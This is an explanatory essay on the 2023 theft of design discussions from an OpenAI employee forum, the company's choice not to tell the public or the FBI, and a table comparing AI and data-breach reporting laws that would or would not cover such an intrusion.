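In early 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from The New York Times.

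According to the newspaper, executives decided not to announce the intrusion because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Other employees also feared that if a lone hacker could get in, a state could too. Aschenbrenner later called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" in a podcast interview. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and he has said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this, disputed his description of its security, and said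 it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

OpenAI had better reasons for not telling the public than for not telling the FBI. Customers could have done nothing to protect themselves, and an announcement might have attracted other hackers. But the company could not be sure who the hacker was or who might later buy the material. The FBI might have recognised the methods from another case, and OpenAI could have told it in confidence. The absence of customer data was also irrelevant to national security, since a foreign laboratory would have been more interested in the design discussions.

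### When the law requires a report

Most of the rules that would apply to such an intrusion today are newer than the intrusion itself, and they leave a large gap.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Would it cover the 2023 intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Certain safety incidents, including access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
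| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents; companies that follow the code include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of weights | 5 days for such a breach | Arguable |
| US stock-market rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors in a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | No, as OpenAI was not listed |
| California's data-breach law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days | Only if the forum held such data |
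| EU data-protection law | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | 72 hours | Only if the forum held such data |
| US defence contract rules | Incidents that affect protected defence information | 72 hours | Only if the forum held such information |

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

If a foreign state secretly copied a company's model weights, California's act would not require the company to report the theft unless someone died or was injured as a result. The act's definition does not cover stolen training methods. A listed company would have to judge whether investors would care about the theft, and at a company of Google's size they might not care about even a theft like Ding's. American law therefore leaves most decisions about disclosing stolen research to the companies themselves, which have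 obvious reasons to stay quiet.

A company can set its own disclosure rule in advance, while nobody's reputation is at stake. It could promise to tell the board and the FBI of any theft of model weights or restricted research within three days, and to warn other laboratories if the same method might work against them. A public statement can wait until it would no longer help the thief or name a suspect who hasn't been charged. The statement should describe the type of material but not its contents, because a trade secret loses that status once it is published.
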